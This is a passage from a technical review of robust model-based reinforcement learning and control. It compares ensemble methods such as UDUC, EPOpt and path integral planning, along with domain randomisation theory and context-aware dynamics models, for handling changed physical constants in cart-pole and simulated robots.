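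Zhang and colleagues interpret the larger spread in mass as a sign that UDUC focuses more on mass. Gym's equations suggest instead that mass affects the predictions less. In these equations, a 10 N push changes the angular velocity of the upright training pole by 0.146 rad/s per step. With 8 times the mass, the change is 0.125 rad/s, only 15% less, and the push also moves the cart 15% less. Doubling the length halves the change in angular velocity to 0.073 rad/s. An ensemble member that models a much heavier pole may therefore change its predictions only as much as one that models a slightly longer pole.

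For the same reason, an eightfold increase in mass adds less coverage than it seems to. The heaviest ensemble members model a pole with a mass of about 0.8, while the test goes up to 10. The low-force feedback rule for a pole of mass 0.8 has k = 35 and drops any pole heavier than about 2.6, so even a controller tuned to the heaviest members would fail on about three quarters of the tested range. The planner in this experiment may do better because it doesn't penalize force, but none of its ensemble members represents a pole that heavy.

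UDUC may have beaten the uniform ensemble only because it covered a wider range, so the comparison doesn't show that learning the spread is better than choosing it by hand. The uniform ensemble's masses are equally spaced on both sides of 0.1, and a mass can't be negative, so they can't exceed 0.2. For the same reason, its lengths can't exceed 2.0. A fair comparison would use nine hand-chosen members that span the same masses and lengths as UDUC's, for example masses from 0.0125 to 0.8 on a logarithmic scale.

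The members' starting values also matter, but the paper doesn't list them among its settings for this task. The ordinary loss pulls a badly placed member back to the training pole's values. At τ = 1 the contrastive loss removes much of that pull, so members that start far apart may stay far apart. One could start all nine members at the training values to measure how much of the spread UDUC creates.

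### Temperature, ensemble size and self-regularisation

The ablations vary one design choice at a time on the same cart-pole. An intermediate temperature works best because ensemble members too far from the training pole make control of that pole worse. Wu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in image recognition. On one set of images, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.2 raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, but they warn that a worst case over negatives can overweight the hardest ones.

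Adding members also helped at first, but then the gain levelled off. Nine members can cover two constants with a three-by-three grid, but an equally fine grid over six constants needs 729 members. UDUC doesn't have to fill a grid, though, and Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason the gain levelled off: with many members, the loss pushes each one in too many directions at once.

### Spread in weights and spread in physics

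In the cart-pole experiment, the contrastive loss could change only each member's mass and length, so every member remained a possible pole. The recordings came from a single setting, but the equations already specified how motion depends on mass and length. Someone who has those equations can choose the masses and lengths directly, without a contrastive loss. The method would be most useful where the equations are unknown, and there the members are neural networks.

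The networks in an ensemble can differ in ways that no change in the pole's mass or length would produce. In Gym's simulator, the next angle is θ + 0.02θ̇ for every mass and length, so models of different poles should all predict the same next angle. The UDUC loss sums over all the state variables, so a network can lower it by predicting a different angle just as well as by predicting a different angular velocity. A network can also behave like a heavy pole when the cart pushes right and a light one when it pushes left. A planner could exploit such a network by always pushing to the side where control looks easiest.

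This kind of error is hard to recognise at a single state, because some combination of mass and length may give the same two accelerations. To detect it, an experimenter could find the mass and length whose equations best match each trained network over a range of states and pushes. A small remaining mismatch would mean that the network has learned something like the dynamics of another pole, while a large one would mean that its predictions are different but don't closely fit any mass and length.

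Greater spread among the weights isn't enough either, because networks with diverse weights can still compute similar functions (Tiulpin and Blaschko, 2021, *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles*). UDUC avoids this problem because its loss compares predictions, but different predictions can still be physically impossible.

Work on physics-informed networks, which are trained to satisfy a differential equation, supports treating the physical constants explicitly. *Repulsive Ensembles for Bayesian Inference in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) tested ensembles with a repulsion term that pushes members apart during training. On simple equations, ordinary ensembles greatly underestimated the uncertainty. Repulsion worked best when it acted on both the functions and the equations' unknown parameters. For a controller, this would mean giving each member its own mass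 and length and letting a network learn only what the equations leave out.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise recommends repulsion when members collapse to similar functions, but papers differ on where to apply it. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) warns that repulsion on the training data harms accuracy by making members disagree where they should be confident, and it uses separate, artificial inputs instead. That is sensible for recognising unfamiliar inputs. To cover a parameter shift, however, the members have to differ in familiar states too, as they do in UDUC, which lowers accuracy on the nominal system.

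### The walker and the humanoid

For larger robots, Zhang and colleagues used ensembles of neural networks, with five members for the walker and seven for the humanoid. They trained policies inside these ensembles following MBPO, for 200,000 time steps on the default robot. The tasks were standing and walking for the walker, and walking for the humanoid. They compared plain MBPO with three versions that each add a term to the model's loss.

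The first addition is L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights. It tends to make predictions smoother but gives members no reason to differ. The second comes from Tiulpin and Blaschko, who build an ensemble one member at a time and penalise each new member k by

log Σ_{j<k} exp( −c ‖f_k − f_j‖² ),

where f_k and f_j are the members' predictions and c sets the scale. They derive this term from an f-divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and tested it on recognising unfamiliar images. UDUC is the third addition. With a fixed variance, its extra term has the same form with c = 1/(τσ²), except that it also includes the recorded state and the member's own past prediction. On the robots, the networks learn their variances too, and UDUC affects these as well, while the f-divergence term acts only on the mean predictions.

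The four methods, each trained five times, reached nearly the same reward on the default robots. The tests then varied one constant at a time, over 20 values each: thigh length, torso length, joint damping and friction for the walker, and head size, friction and joint damping for the humanoid. Reward fell for every method as the constants moved away from their training values. UDUC earned the highest reward over most of the ranges and had clearly better Robust-AUC scores. Its advantage was greatest for constants that strongly affect the motion, such as the walker's joint damping and the humanoid's head size. L2 and f-divergence regularisation helped in a few cases but sometimes did worse than plain MBPO.

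These results are encouraging, but the spread among members may not have caused them. Zhang and colleagues increased the strength of each added term until performance on the default robot dropped. For UDUC this gave a coefficient of 0.01 for standing and 0.001 for the two walking tasks. At 0.001, the slope formula puts a member's prediction on the opposite side of the recorded state from the candidates' average, and only about a thousandth as far away from that state. This holds whether the coefficient multiplies the contrastive term at τ = 1 or stands for 1/τ. Where data are plentiful, the members' mean predictions should therefore agree almost as closely as in an ordinary ensemble.

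Early in training, the term made the walker's UDUC ensemble fit the data more slowly than the other ensembles and left it more uncertain. This may have helped the policy, or the term may have acted as a general regulariser. Measuring how much the trained members disagree on recordings of the default walker would help to distinguish these explanations from a lasting spread in the dynamics.

Neither experiment tests a planner that uses contrastively trained networks, which is the case that matters for most MPC controllers with learned models. The cart-pole test combines a planner with the true equations, and the robot tests combine learned networks with a trained policy. The robot tests also lack a comparison with a method designed for worst-case physics. No independent replication of UDUC appears to have been published since 2024.

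### Giving the variation a direction

A worst-case method changes the model in ways that lower the controller's reward. *Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Adversarial Auxiliary Model* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2024) also trains on one setting. It adds a second network to MBPO that makes the ordinary model's predictions more pessimistic. One term in this network's loss keeps it close to the ordinary model in KL divergence, and the other makes transitions with high expected reward less probable. The policy trains on the pessimistic predictions, so it and the second network have opposing objectives, as a worst-case problem requires.

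With three training runs per method, this method was more robust than plain MBPO in most tests. The tests varied the pole's mass in a cart-and-pole task, and the torso mass and friction of two walking robots. The method often did worse than an earlier one that can disturb the simulator itself during training. On a one-legged hopping robot, the second network made the torso rotate faster, the leg joints move more slowly and the robot advance less. These changes make the robot harder to control, but the loss doesn't require them to match one consistent set of masses. Herremans and colleagues also had to add noise to the actions, because the KL set isn't well defined for a deterministic simulator.

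*Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (Ball, Lu and colleagues, 2021) varies the learned model more simply. It multiplies the predicted change in each state variable by its own random factor, so the next state becomes s + z·(s′ − s), where z is the vector of factors. The policy trains on these altered transitions and receives z as an extra input. The method can cover a changed robot only if some z brings the learned model close to the robot's true dynamics.

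The cart-pole equations show when this works. Near upright, tripling the pole's length divides every change in angular velocity by three and leaves the cart's motion the same. Multiplying the change in angular velocity by 1/3 and everything else by 1 therefore reproduces the longer pole. No constant factor does this for mass. For a pole leaning 5.7° to the right, raising m from 0.1 to 10 multiplies the change in angular velocity by about −0.03 if the cart is pushed right and by 0.55 if it is pushed left. Ball and colleagues expect the correct factor to depend on the state, and during the test they estimate it at each step from the latest motion.

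They compared their method with MOPO, a method related to MBPO that learns from fixed recordings and avoids states where the model is uncertain. The recordings came from controllers of different quality. The scores are averages over combinations of changed mass and damping, 49 for the half-cheetah and 25 for the walker.

| Recordings | Robot | MOPO | With random factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Half-cheetah | 2,303 | 2,818 |
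| Random actions | Walker | 569 | 706 |
| Mixed | Half-cheetah | 3,447 | 3,948 |
| Mixed | Walker | 946 | 1,317 |
| Medium | Half-cheetah | 2,954 | 2,967 |
| Medium | Walker | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Medium and expert | Half-cheetah | 1,590 | 2,885 |
| Medium and expert | Walker | 1,062 | 2,521 |

All eight averages improved, and five of the improvements were statistically significant. The averages include the unchanged robot, so part of the gain may come from better learning in general. Most random combinations of factors don't correspond to any real robot, yet the policy became more robust. This weakens the objection that UDUC's networks may represent impossible physics. Varied dynamics can apparently help a policy even when most of the variation is unphysical, at least if some of it resembles the change the policy later faces.

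In one experiment, Ball and colleagues calculated the factors from the true simulators of the default half-cheetah and of one with 1.5 times the mass and damping. A policy trained with these factors, on states from the default robot, did better than one trained on the changed robot for 100,000 steps. Knowing how the physics changed was enough to train this policy, without any states or rewards from the changed robot. When the size of the body parts changed instead, estimating the factors during the test gave lower scores than leaving them all at 1, possibly because no simple rescaling describes such a change.

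A simulator with adjustable constants can supply the direction. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of critics, which are networks that estimate future reward. The critics fit data from the nominal simulator. On data from a simulator with a slightly varied constant, a diversity term pushes their estimates away from the usual training targets. If the critics then disagree about a small set of recordings from the real system, the program adds the varied data to the normal training data and widens the variation, repeating this until the disagreement falls below a threshold. By then the policy has trained on many settings, so the method's coverage comes from the varied data, and the diversity term is mainly useful for deciding when to stop.

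An experiment with policies rather than dynamics models shows that adding members to an ensemble helps little by itself. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), each policy in an ensemble receives a different random part of the robot's measurements and keeps learning while the robot runs. After a sudden sensor fault, this ensemble recovered most of its performance, while an ensemble whose members all received every measurement failed and did not recover. Hiding measurements prepares the members for losing a sensor because it imitates that fault. But imitating a heavier pole requires some knowledge of how mass affects motion, which recordings of one pole don't contain.

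## How should a controller plan with an ensemble that spans a region of parameters?

A simulator with adjustable constants provides this knowledge directly. For each ensemble member, an engineer can draw a pole mass and a length and put them into the equations of motion. Without a simulator, the engineer can record data from several machines with different masses and fit one network to each. The recordings have to stay separate, because networks trained on samples of the pooled data all learn the same average machine and the spread disappears.

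Designing a controller on many such systems at once is usually called domain randomisation. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines it as minimising the average cost over a distribution of parameters. The paper traces it to a 2017 method for moving controllers from simulation to real robots. Goals other than the average are possible, and the choice of goal determines which poles the controller protects.

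### What coverage requires

An ensemble can protect a controller only if a single policy works for all its members. On the cart-pole, such policies exist for a wide region of parameters. The feedback rule F = kθ + dθ̇ with k = 120 and d = 10 steadies both a pole of mass 10 with half-length 0.5 and a pole of mass 0.1 with half-length 0.1, as long as the tilt is small and the force stays within the motor's limit. But if the motor's wires might be swapped, a command to push right could push left. A rule that balances the pole on one of these carts topples it on the other, so adding both carts to the ensemble doesn't help, and the controller has to identify which one it has.

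The real system also has to behave like some point in the region, though its constants needn't match that point. Abraham, Handa and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Generalization under Parameter Uncertainty using Path Integral Control*, had a robot arm push a block of unknown mass and friction to a target. The controller estimated the mass at 0.256 kg when it was 0.164 kg, because extra mass and extra friction both make a block harder to push. The estimates of mass and friction were both wrong, but a block with those values moved like the real one, so the arm still completed the task.

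### Average, worst case and worst fraction

Suppose an ensemble has five equally likely members, and three plans earn the following invented returns, out of a possible 200.

| Pole mass | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 170 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 170 | 90 |
| 1 | 190 | 160 | 90 |
| 3 | 150 | 130 | 85 |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Average** | **150** | 140 | 87 |
| **Worst case** | 10 | 70 | **80** |
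| **Average of the worst two** | 80 | **100** | 82.5 |

Plan A has the highest average score, but it drops the heaviest pole almost at once. Plan C has the best worst-case score, but it scores 80 points less than plan B on each of the two lightest poles to gain 10 points on the heaviest. Plan B has the highest average over the worst 40%.

The average depends on how likely each pole is. If the heaviest pole had a probability above 31% and the other poles were equally likely, plan B would have the best average. The worst case doesn't depend on these probabilities, but it does depend on where the region ends. If we add a pole so heavy that every plan earns 10 points on it, all three plans have the same worst case, so we can no longer use it to choose between them.

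One remedy is to measure how far each plan's return falls short of the best return available for that pole. The largest shortfall is 70 points for plan A, 30 for B and 110 for C, so B is best by this measure. A pole that no plan can save adds no shortfall. The robust controller that Fujinami and colleagues analyse minimises the worst shortfall.

A single formula can also cover the whole range from average to worst case. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, try the entropic risk, which for returns R is

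−(1/t) log E[exp(−tR)].

With t near zero it is the average, and as t grows it approaches the worst case. In the table, t = 0.001 selects plan A, t = 0.02 plan B and t = 0.5 plan C.

### EPOpt: training on the worst tenth

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) uses the worst fraction to train a policy. Its ensemble members are simulators with different constants, so the method needs no learned dynamics model. Each constant is drawn from a source distribution, a bell curve cut off at both ends. The table gives the ranges for two simulated robots, the one-legged hopper and the half-cheetah, with the mean and standard deviation in brackets.

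| Constant | Hopper | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Ground friction | 1.5 to 2.5 (2 ± 0.25) | 0.3 to 0.7 (0.5 ± 0.1) |
| Joint inertia | 0.5 to 1.5 (1 ± 0.25) | 0.05 to 0.2 (0.125 ± 0.04) |
| Torso mass | 3 to 9 (6 ± 1.5) | 3 to 9 (6 ± 1.5) |
| Joint damping | 1 to 4 (2.5 ± 1) | 0.5 to 2.5 (1.5 ± 0.5) |

The goal is to maximise the average return over the worst fraction ε of systems, known in finance as conditional value at risk. In each iteration, the program draws 240 sets of constants and runs the current policy once on each, for up to 1,000 steps. With ε = 0.1, it keeps the 24 runs with the lowest return and improves the policy on only those, using trust region policy optimisation, a forerunner of PPO. The first 100 iterations use all 240 runs. When Rajeswaran and colleagues used only the worst tenth from the start, learning was unstable, probably because the policy had too few successful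 runs to learn from.

They then tested the hopper on a grid of constants from the same region. "Mean constants" in the table is a policy trained only on the hopper at the centre of the source distribution.

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean constants | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| All runs (ε = 1) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
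| ε = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 | 3,362 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

A return above 2,500 roughly means that the hopper moved forward for the whole episode without falling. By that measure, the policy trained on a single hopper failed in more than half of the tests. Training on varied hoppers cut the failure rate to between a quarter and a half. Concentrating on the worst tenth of runs cut it to between 5% and 10%, but mean return fell by 5%. Using only the worst twentieth, which leaves 12 runs for each update, lowered the mean further and brought no clear gain.

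Rajeswaran and colleagues' performance maps for the half-cheetah likewise show the worst-tenth policy doing well over the whole region. In another hopper experiment, they varied friction, damping and inertia but kept the torso mass at 6 in all the simulators. The resulting policy still handled a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass varied too. Varying some constants can therefore help a policy tolerate changes in others, perhaps because a gait that tolerates uncertain friction also tolerates some extra weight.

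If the real system lies far outside the region, EPOpt can move the region. The program runs the policy on the real system, records the motion τ, and draws many candidate sets of constants ξᵢ. Each candidate gets the weight

wᵢ ∝ L(τ|ξᵢ) · p(ξᵢ) / q(ξᵢ),

where L is the probability of the recorded motion under ξᵢ, p the current source distribution and q the distribution that supplied the candidates. A new bell curve fitted to the weighted candidates becomes the source distribution, and the policy trains on it. Starting from a badly placed distribution over mass and friction, the hopper passed 2,500 after 5 runs on the target system and had a good policy after 11. Trust region policy optimisation alone would have needed more than 20,000 runs there. This comparison leaves out the simulated runs, which cost computing time but can't damage a machine. Since the policy trains again after every update,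 these results aren't zero-shot.

### Does the worst fraction beat plain randomisation?

Packer and colleagues tested EPOpt with the two model-free methods from their benchmark, A2C and PPO, and concluded that both generalise well without it. EPOpt improved PPO but not A2C. The table compares success rates in percent for the simpler of their two network designs.

| Task | PPO, interpolation | EPOpt with PPO, interpolation | PPO, extrapolation | EPOpt with PPO, extrapolation |
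|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Acrobot | 72.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| Mountain car | 84.1 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Pendulum | 31.8 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 95.0 | 99.3 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 39.7 | 80.8 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| **Average** | 70.6 | 85.2 | 48.4 | 59.3 |

EPOpt's 11-point lead over plain PPO in extrapolation comes almost entirely from the pendulum, which plain PPO failed to learn even with fixed physics. Without that task, EPOpt averages 60.2 and plain PPO 58.0. Plain A2C averages 63.7 in extrapolation, more than PPO with or without EPOpt. EPOpt with A2C scored zero on four of the six tasks, possibly because A2C normally updates its policy every 5 to 15 steps, whereas EPOpt needs a batch of complete episodes before each update.

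The conflict with Rajeswaran and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their big improvement in mean return came simply from varying the physics in training, which the plain methods in the interpolation test also do. Focusing on the worst tenth should help where plain randomisation leaves many failures, as on the hopper, where interpolation success doubled. On the cart-pole, plain PPO already balanced every pole in the random range, so EPOpt could not improve on it.

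The extrapolation score is also poorly suited to evaluating EPOpt. Two of its three pairings train on one fixed system, so the worst tenth of episodes differ from the rest only in their starting states and random actions. Packer and colleagues also trained for only 15,000 episodes, compared with 48,000 in the hopper experiment, and used only the worst tenth of episodes in the last third of training. Their results are good evidence that randomisation provides most of the benefit, but weaker evidence of how much training on the worst fraction adds over longer runs.

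### Planning with a weighted ensemble

EPOpt trains a policy in advance, but Abraham and colleagues plan at every step with an ensemble of physics simulators. They extend model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a sampling planner that blends all its candidate plans, whereas the cross-entropy method keeps the best few.

The planner starts from the action sequence left over from the previous step. For each of N members, it creates K variations by adding random changes δu to the actions, and it simulates each variation with that member's constants ξₙ to get a total cost S. It then updates every action:

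u_t ← u_t + Σₙ Σₖ ωₙₖ δu_{t,n,k}, with ωₙₖ = p(ξₙ) exp(−Sₙₖ/λ) / Σ p(ξ) exp(−S/λ).

The sum in the denominator runs over all members and variations. Variations with low cost get more weight in the plan, and members with a high probability p(ξₙ) have more influence on it. The temperature λ sets how strongly cost affects the weights.

The shared denominator has a side effect. Take a light and a heavy pole, equally likely, with λ = 1 and two variations each:

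| Pole | Extra push | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 N | 2 | 67% |
| Light | 5 N | 3 | 24% |
| Heavy | 1 N | 10 | 0.02% |
| Heavy | 5 N | 4 | 9% |

The planner adds 2.3 N, although the heavy pole needs 5 N. Every action scores worse with the heavy pole, so that member gets only 9% of the weight. If each member's weights were scaled to sum to its probability, the planner would add 3.5 N. As written, the rule favours the members that are easiest to control, which is the opposite of what EPOpt does. A higher temperature reduces this effect, and observations can correct it if the real pole is heavy.

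After each step, the program compares the measured next state with each member's prediction and multiplies that member's probability, p(ξₙ), by the likelihood of the measurement under that member. Suppose an upright pole gets a 10 N push and its angular velocity changes by 0.25 rad/s, with measurement noise of 0.05 rad/s. Members with masses 0.1, 1 and 10 predicted changes of 0.293, 0.240 and 0.086. If they started with equal probabilities, they now have 41%, 58% and 0.3%. When a few members hold most of the probability, the program draws a new set around the current mean and adds noise to keep some variety.

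Abraham and colleagues used small ensembles on quite complicated robots:

| Task | Unknown constants | Members | Variations per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah backflip (simulated) | 6 masses, 7 joint dampings | 20 | 4 |
| Turning a die in a robot hand (simulated) | Mass of the die, 18 motor gains | 20 | 2 |
| Opening a door with a robot hand (simulated) | Hinge direction and position | 40 | 1 |
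| Opening a drawer (real arm) | Direction and position of the joint | 10 | 2 |
| Pushing a block (real arm) | Mass, friction | 10 | 1 |
| Tipping a box on its side (real arm) | Mass, friction | 10 | 1 |

The half-cheetah managed its backflip within 400 steps, while the estimates took about 1,000 steps to reach the true values. On the die task, the ensemble's success rate was similar to that of an oracle with the correct motor gains, even before the ensemble's estimates settled after about 4 seconds. The planner did much worse with a single set of wrong gains.

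Most of these results mix two benefits, because the ensemble covers a range of constants and also narrows that range during the task. The box is the clearest case of coverage alone, since the arm brushed across its top and tipped it over before the estimates could settle. With the block, the arm began with light taps and pushed more firmly as the estimates improved. Abraham and colleagues attribute this caution to the uncertainty, but their task objective also penalises contact force, which would encourage light taps with any model. The robot experiments were single demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the method can run in real time on hardware but not how often it works.

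### One pole for the whole plan

EPOpt and the path integral planner keep one set of constants for an entire simulated run, but trajectory sampling can pick a new ensemble member at every step. Switching members makes little difference in an ordinary ensemble, because they are nearly alike. If the members are deliberately made to differ in mass, switching at every step simulates a pole whose mass changes fifty times a second.

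In one example, half the members of an ensemble have a pole mass of 0.1 and half have a pole mass of 10, and the cart pushes an upright pole with 10 N for five steps. If each simulated run keeps the same member throughout, the angular velocity changes by 1.46 rad/s in half of the runs and by 0.43 rad/s in the other half, ignoring gravity. If each run switches to a randomly chosen member at every step, the changes average about 0.95 rad/s, with a standard deviation of 0.23. Most runs then resemble a medium pole that isn't in the ensemble and is easier to control than a heavy one. Over a 25-step plan with a steady push, switching understates the spread in angular velocity by a factor of five.

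The averaging can also hide a failure completely. Near upright, the switching pole behaves on average like one with a = 31 and b = 0.95, which a feedback rule can balance with k above 33 N/rad. The rule with k = 50 and d = 10 therefore balances the switching pole. It also balances the light pole but drops the heavy one, which needs k of at least 108 N/rad. The UDUC planner on the cart-pole switched members at every step, so its nine poles may have given less protection than they would have with fixed members.

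Fujinami and colleagues draw the same distinction in their policy-gradient paper. They describe the controllers from earlier work on linear systems, which redrew the variation at each time step, as robust mainly in an average sense. Redrawing is right for motor noise but not for a pole's mass, which stays the same at every step.

### Choosing the worst at every step

Many worst-case methods also let the physics change from step to step, but they choose the change that does the most harm. To keep the computation manageable, the theory of robust decision processes usually assumes that the worst case for one state and action is independent of the worst case for every other. On the cart-pole, this assumption allows a pole that is heavy whenever the cart tries to catch it and light whenever the cart pushes too far. A real pole's mass doesn't change this way, so the controller prepares for more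 than it needs to.

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to a policy that has already been trained. Their 2024 method trained a pessimistic second network alongside the policy. The new method leaves MBPO's training unchanged and adds a path integral planner at run time that starts from the trained policy. After the ordinary model predicts a next state, the method shifts that state by up to a fixed distance in the direction that most reduces the expected future reward. The planner then searches for actions that still do well along these worsened paths.

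The tests used five trained policies per task and changed the hopper's torso mass and friction and the reacher's damping and gear ratio, singly and in pairs. The planner reduced the loss of reward in every case. In an ablation, planning without the shifts still brought a large part of the gain on the reacher, but on the hopper it often did not help.

The permitted distance has to suit the robot. On the hopper, performance under changed torso mass improved up to a distance setting between 0.045 and 0.075 and had dropped again at 0.12. Herremans and colleagues adjusted the settings by hand until robustness stopped improving, which suggests that they looked at changed physics while tuning, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for a zero-shot test. Planning was also too slow for real-time control of the hopper, which needs a new action every 0.008 seconds in simulation. Each decision took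 0.09 to 0.15 seconds on a graphics card with simulated paths of 20 steps, and the main experiments used 40 steps. On the reacher, a decision took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds, which is close to real time.

The method also cuts each simulated path short where the ensemble members disagree too much. Without this step, the controller on the reacher did worse than the original policy because the planner exploited errors in the model. The cut-off works because all the members learned the same physics, so their disagreement indicates a lack of data. In an ensemble with deliberately different poles, the members disagree everywhere, and the same rule would stop nearly every plan after a few steps. A wide ensemble of learned models needs another way to recognise unreliable predictions. One option is to train several networks for each pole, since disagreement among those networks would still indicate missing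 data.

### The gain that serves the heaviest pole

A controller for a wide region applies the same rule to every system in it, including those that need less force. For the pole of mass 10, the rule with the lowest mean squared force has k = 216 and d = 32. This rule also balances the nominal pole and holds it closer to upright than the nominal pole's own rule does, but it uses 3.4 times the mean squared force if the controller measures continuously, and more than 5 times at the simulator's 0.02 s step. The cautious controller for the cart-pole therefore pushes hard, unlike the one for Abraham and colleagues' block, which tapped lightly.

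The rule also fails on light poles with a half-length below about 0.22, because it over-corrects at every step. A rule such as the one with k = 120 and d = 10 works on shorter poles, but its response is only slightly stronger than the heavy pole requires. As the region widens, the range of response strengths that work for every pole narrows.

Training under varied physics can make larger robots slower. Packer and colleagues observed that half-cheetahs trained this way leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps than those trained on the default robot. They suggest that this gait is slower but makes the robot harder to topple.

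The simplest illustration comes from Fujinami and colleagues, in a system with one state variable:

x′ = ax + u + noise, with true a = 1.05.

Without control, x grows by 5% per step. An engineer who estimates a = 1.01 and designs the optimal controller for that value gets u = −0.042x, but the real state still grows by 0.8% per step. If the engineer only knows that a lies between 0.3 and 1.8, designing for the largest value gives about u = −1.24x, which stabilises every system in the range. The range can't extend much lower, because at a = 0.2 this controller would overshoot by more each step and the state would diverge.

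### What theory adds about averages

Linear theory also shows that optimising the average doesn't always mean neglecting the hardest system. In the invented table, plan A could drop the heaviest pole and still score well on average because no episode loses more than 200 points. Linear-quadratic control uses a cost with no upper limit, measured over an endless run. If a controller fails to stabilise one system in the ensemble, that system's cost is infinite, which makes the average infinite too. Minimising the average therefore requires stabilising every member.

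Fujinami and colleagues compare certainty equivalence, domain randomisation and worst-case control when an engineer estimates an unknown linear system from N experiments. With enough data, the gap from optimal performance shrinks in proportion to 1/N for all three. Certainty equivalence matches the best possible rate up to a constant factor, and so does domain randomisation if its range of systems shrinks with the uncertainty. The bound for worst-case control can be larger by a factor of up to the number of unknown coefficients. With little data, worst-case control has the advantage because it can stabilise the system from a much rougher estimate.

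Their experiments support this account. On a system with three state variables, domain randomisation and worst-case control both needed fewer experiments than certainty equivalence to stabilise the system, and domain randomisation later outperformed worst-case control. On a nonlinear pendulum, they used MPC and averaged each plan's cost over a collection of sampled systems. This worked better than planning with the single best estimate when data were scarce, and equally well when data were plentiful.

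The theory does not prove the early advantage of domain randomisation. When the range of systems is wide, the controller with the best average performance might still do badly near the true system. The theory also assumes that the data come from the system the controller will run on, so that more data narrow the range around the true parameters. After a parameter shift, the range has to stay wide, and the theory does not settle that case.

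In the policy-gradient paper, Fujinami and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the controller that performs best on average across M sampled systems, provided the systems are similar enough. For systems with two state variables, the proof allows the coefficients to differ by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent still worked in their pendulum test, where mass and length each varied between 0.75 and 1.25, which exceeds that limit by a factor of more than a million. They found no failures except where no single controller could stabilise all the systems.

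Gradient descent also needs a starting controller that stabilises every system. To find one, the method shrinks the dynamics of all the systems until they are stable without any control, then improves the controller a little and restores the true dynamics in stages. On a real rotary pendulum with roughly known constants, the averaged controller held the pendulum up more often than one designed for the rough estimates alone.

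### How many members?

A grid with three values per constant has 9 members for mass and length, and 243 for five constants. If a planner simulates every plan once with every member, the number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of members. The cross-entropy planner that Zhang and colleagues used on the cart-pole would need about 9 million predictions per push with 243 members, instead of 750,000 with its 20 particles.

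Random sampling avoids this growth if the goal is a good average. In the policy-gradient paper's bound, the error from using M sampled systems shrinks as 1/√M, a rate that doesn't depend on the number of constants. In the pendulum test, the controller got closer to the best average with each increase in samples, from 10 to 20 to 500.

A random ensemble can still miss rare combinations of constants. Suppose a controller fails only when all five constants lie in the top third of their ranges. This corner makes up 1/243 of the region, and 240 random members miss it with a probability of 37%. With two constants, the corresponding corner makes up a ninth of the region, and 20 members miss it with a probability of less than 10%. EPOpt partly makes up for this by drawing 240 new systems in each iteration, so a bad corner eventually turns up. A planner that has to decide within 0.02 seconds can't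 keep drawing new systems in this way.

Abraham and colleagues' half-cheetah had 13 unknown constants. A grid with three values for each constant would need about 1.6 million ensemble members. Their planner used 20, which is too few to cover the region, but it moves them towards the values that fit the latest measurements, and the half-cheetah's backflip evidently didn't require all 13 constants to be right. EPOpt's adaptation step also needs well-placed samples. Rajeswaran and colleagues warn that this step needs more computation as the number of constants grows, and that it works poorly when the true system is very improbable under the starting distribution.

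## What does a controller gain by identifying or correcting for the new physics while it runs?

A wide ensemble prepares a controller for every pole it might meet, even though it only has to balance one. By observing how that pole responds to each push, the controller can adapt without retraining. One option is to compute a vector from recent transitions, called a context, that stands in for the unknown constants, and feed it to a learned model. Another is to estimate the mass and length and put them into the equations of motion. A controller can also measure how far the motion departs from the nominal prediction and apply force to counteract the difference, whichever constant has changed.

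### What one push reveals

For a motionless upright pole, the cart-pole equations reduce to

ẍ = 4F/(4M + m) and θ̈ = −3F/[l(4M + m)].

Dividing the second by the first gives −3/(4l), which depends only on the pole's length. The table shows the changes after one 0.02 s step.

| Cart-pole | Change in cart velocity (m/s) | Change in angular velocity (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, 10 N push | 0.195 | −0.293 |
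| Half-length 1 | 0.195 | −0.146 |
| Pole mass 1 | 0.160 | −0.240 |
| Push of 8.2 N | 0.160 | −0.240 |

A longer pole is easy to recognise, but a heavier pole looks identical to a weaker motor until the pole leans, when gravity topples the heavier pole faster. At a lean of 5.7°, gravity adds 0.047 rad/s per step to the heavier pole's angular velocity, compared with 0.032 for the nominal pole. Without sensor noise, a few varied transitions are therefore enough to identify the constants. If a controller still performs badly after that, the cause is probably something other than wrongly identified constants.

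### A context from recent transitions

The context-aware dynamics model (CaDM) of Lee and colleagues adds an encoder network to an ordinary dynamics model. The encoder takes the last 5 or 10 actions and the changes of state that followed them, and returns a vector z of ten numbers. A forward model predicts the next state from the current state, the action and z. During training, a backward model also predicts the current state from the next state, the action and z. All three networks train together on

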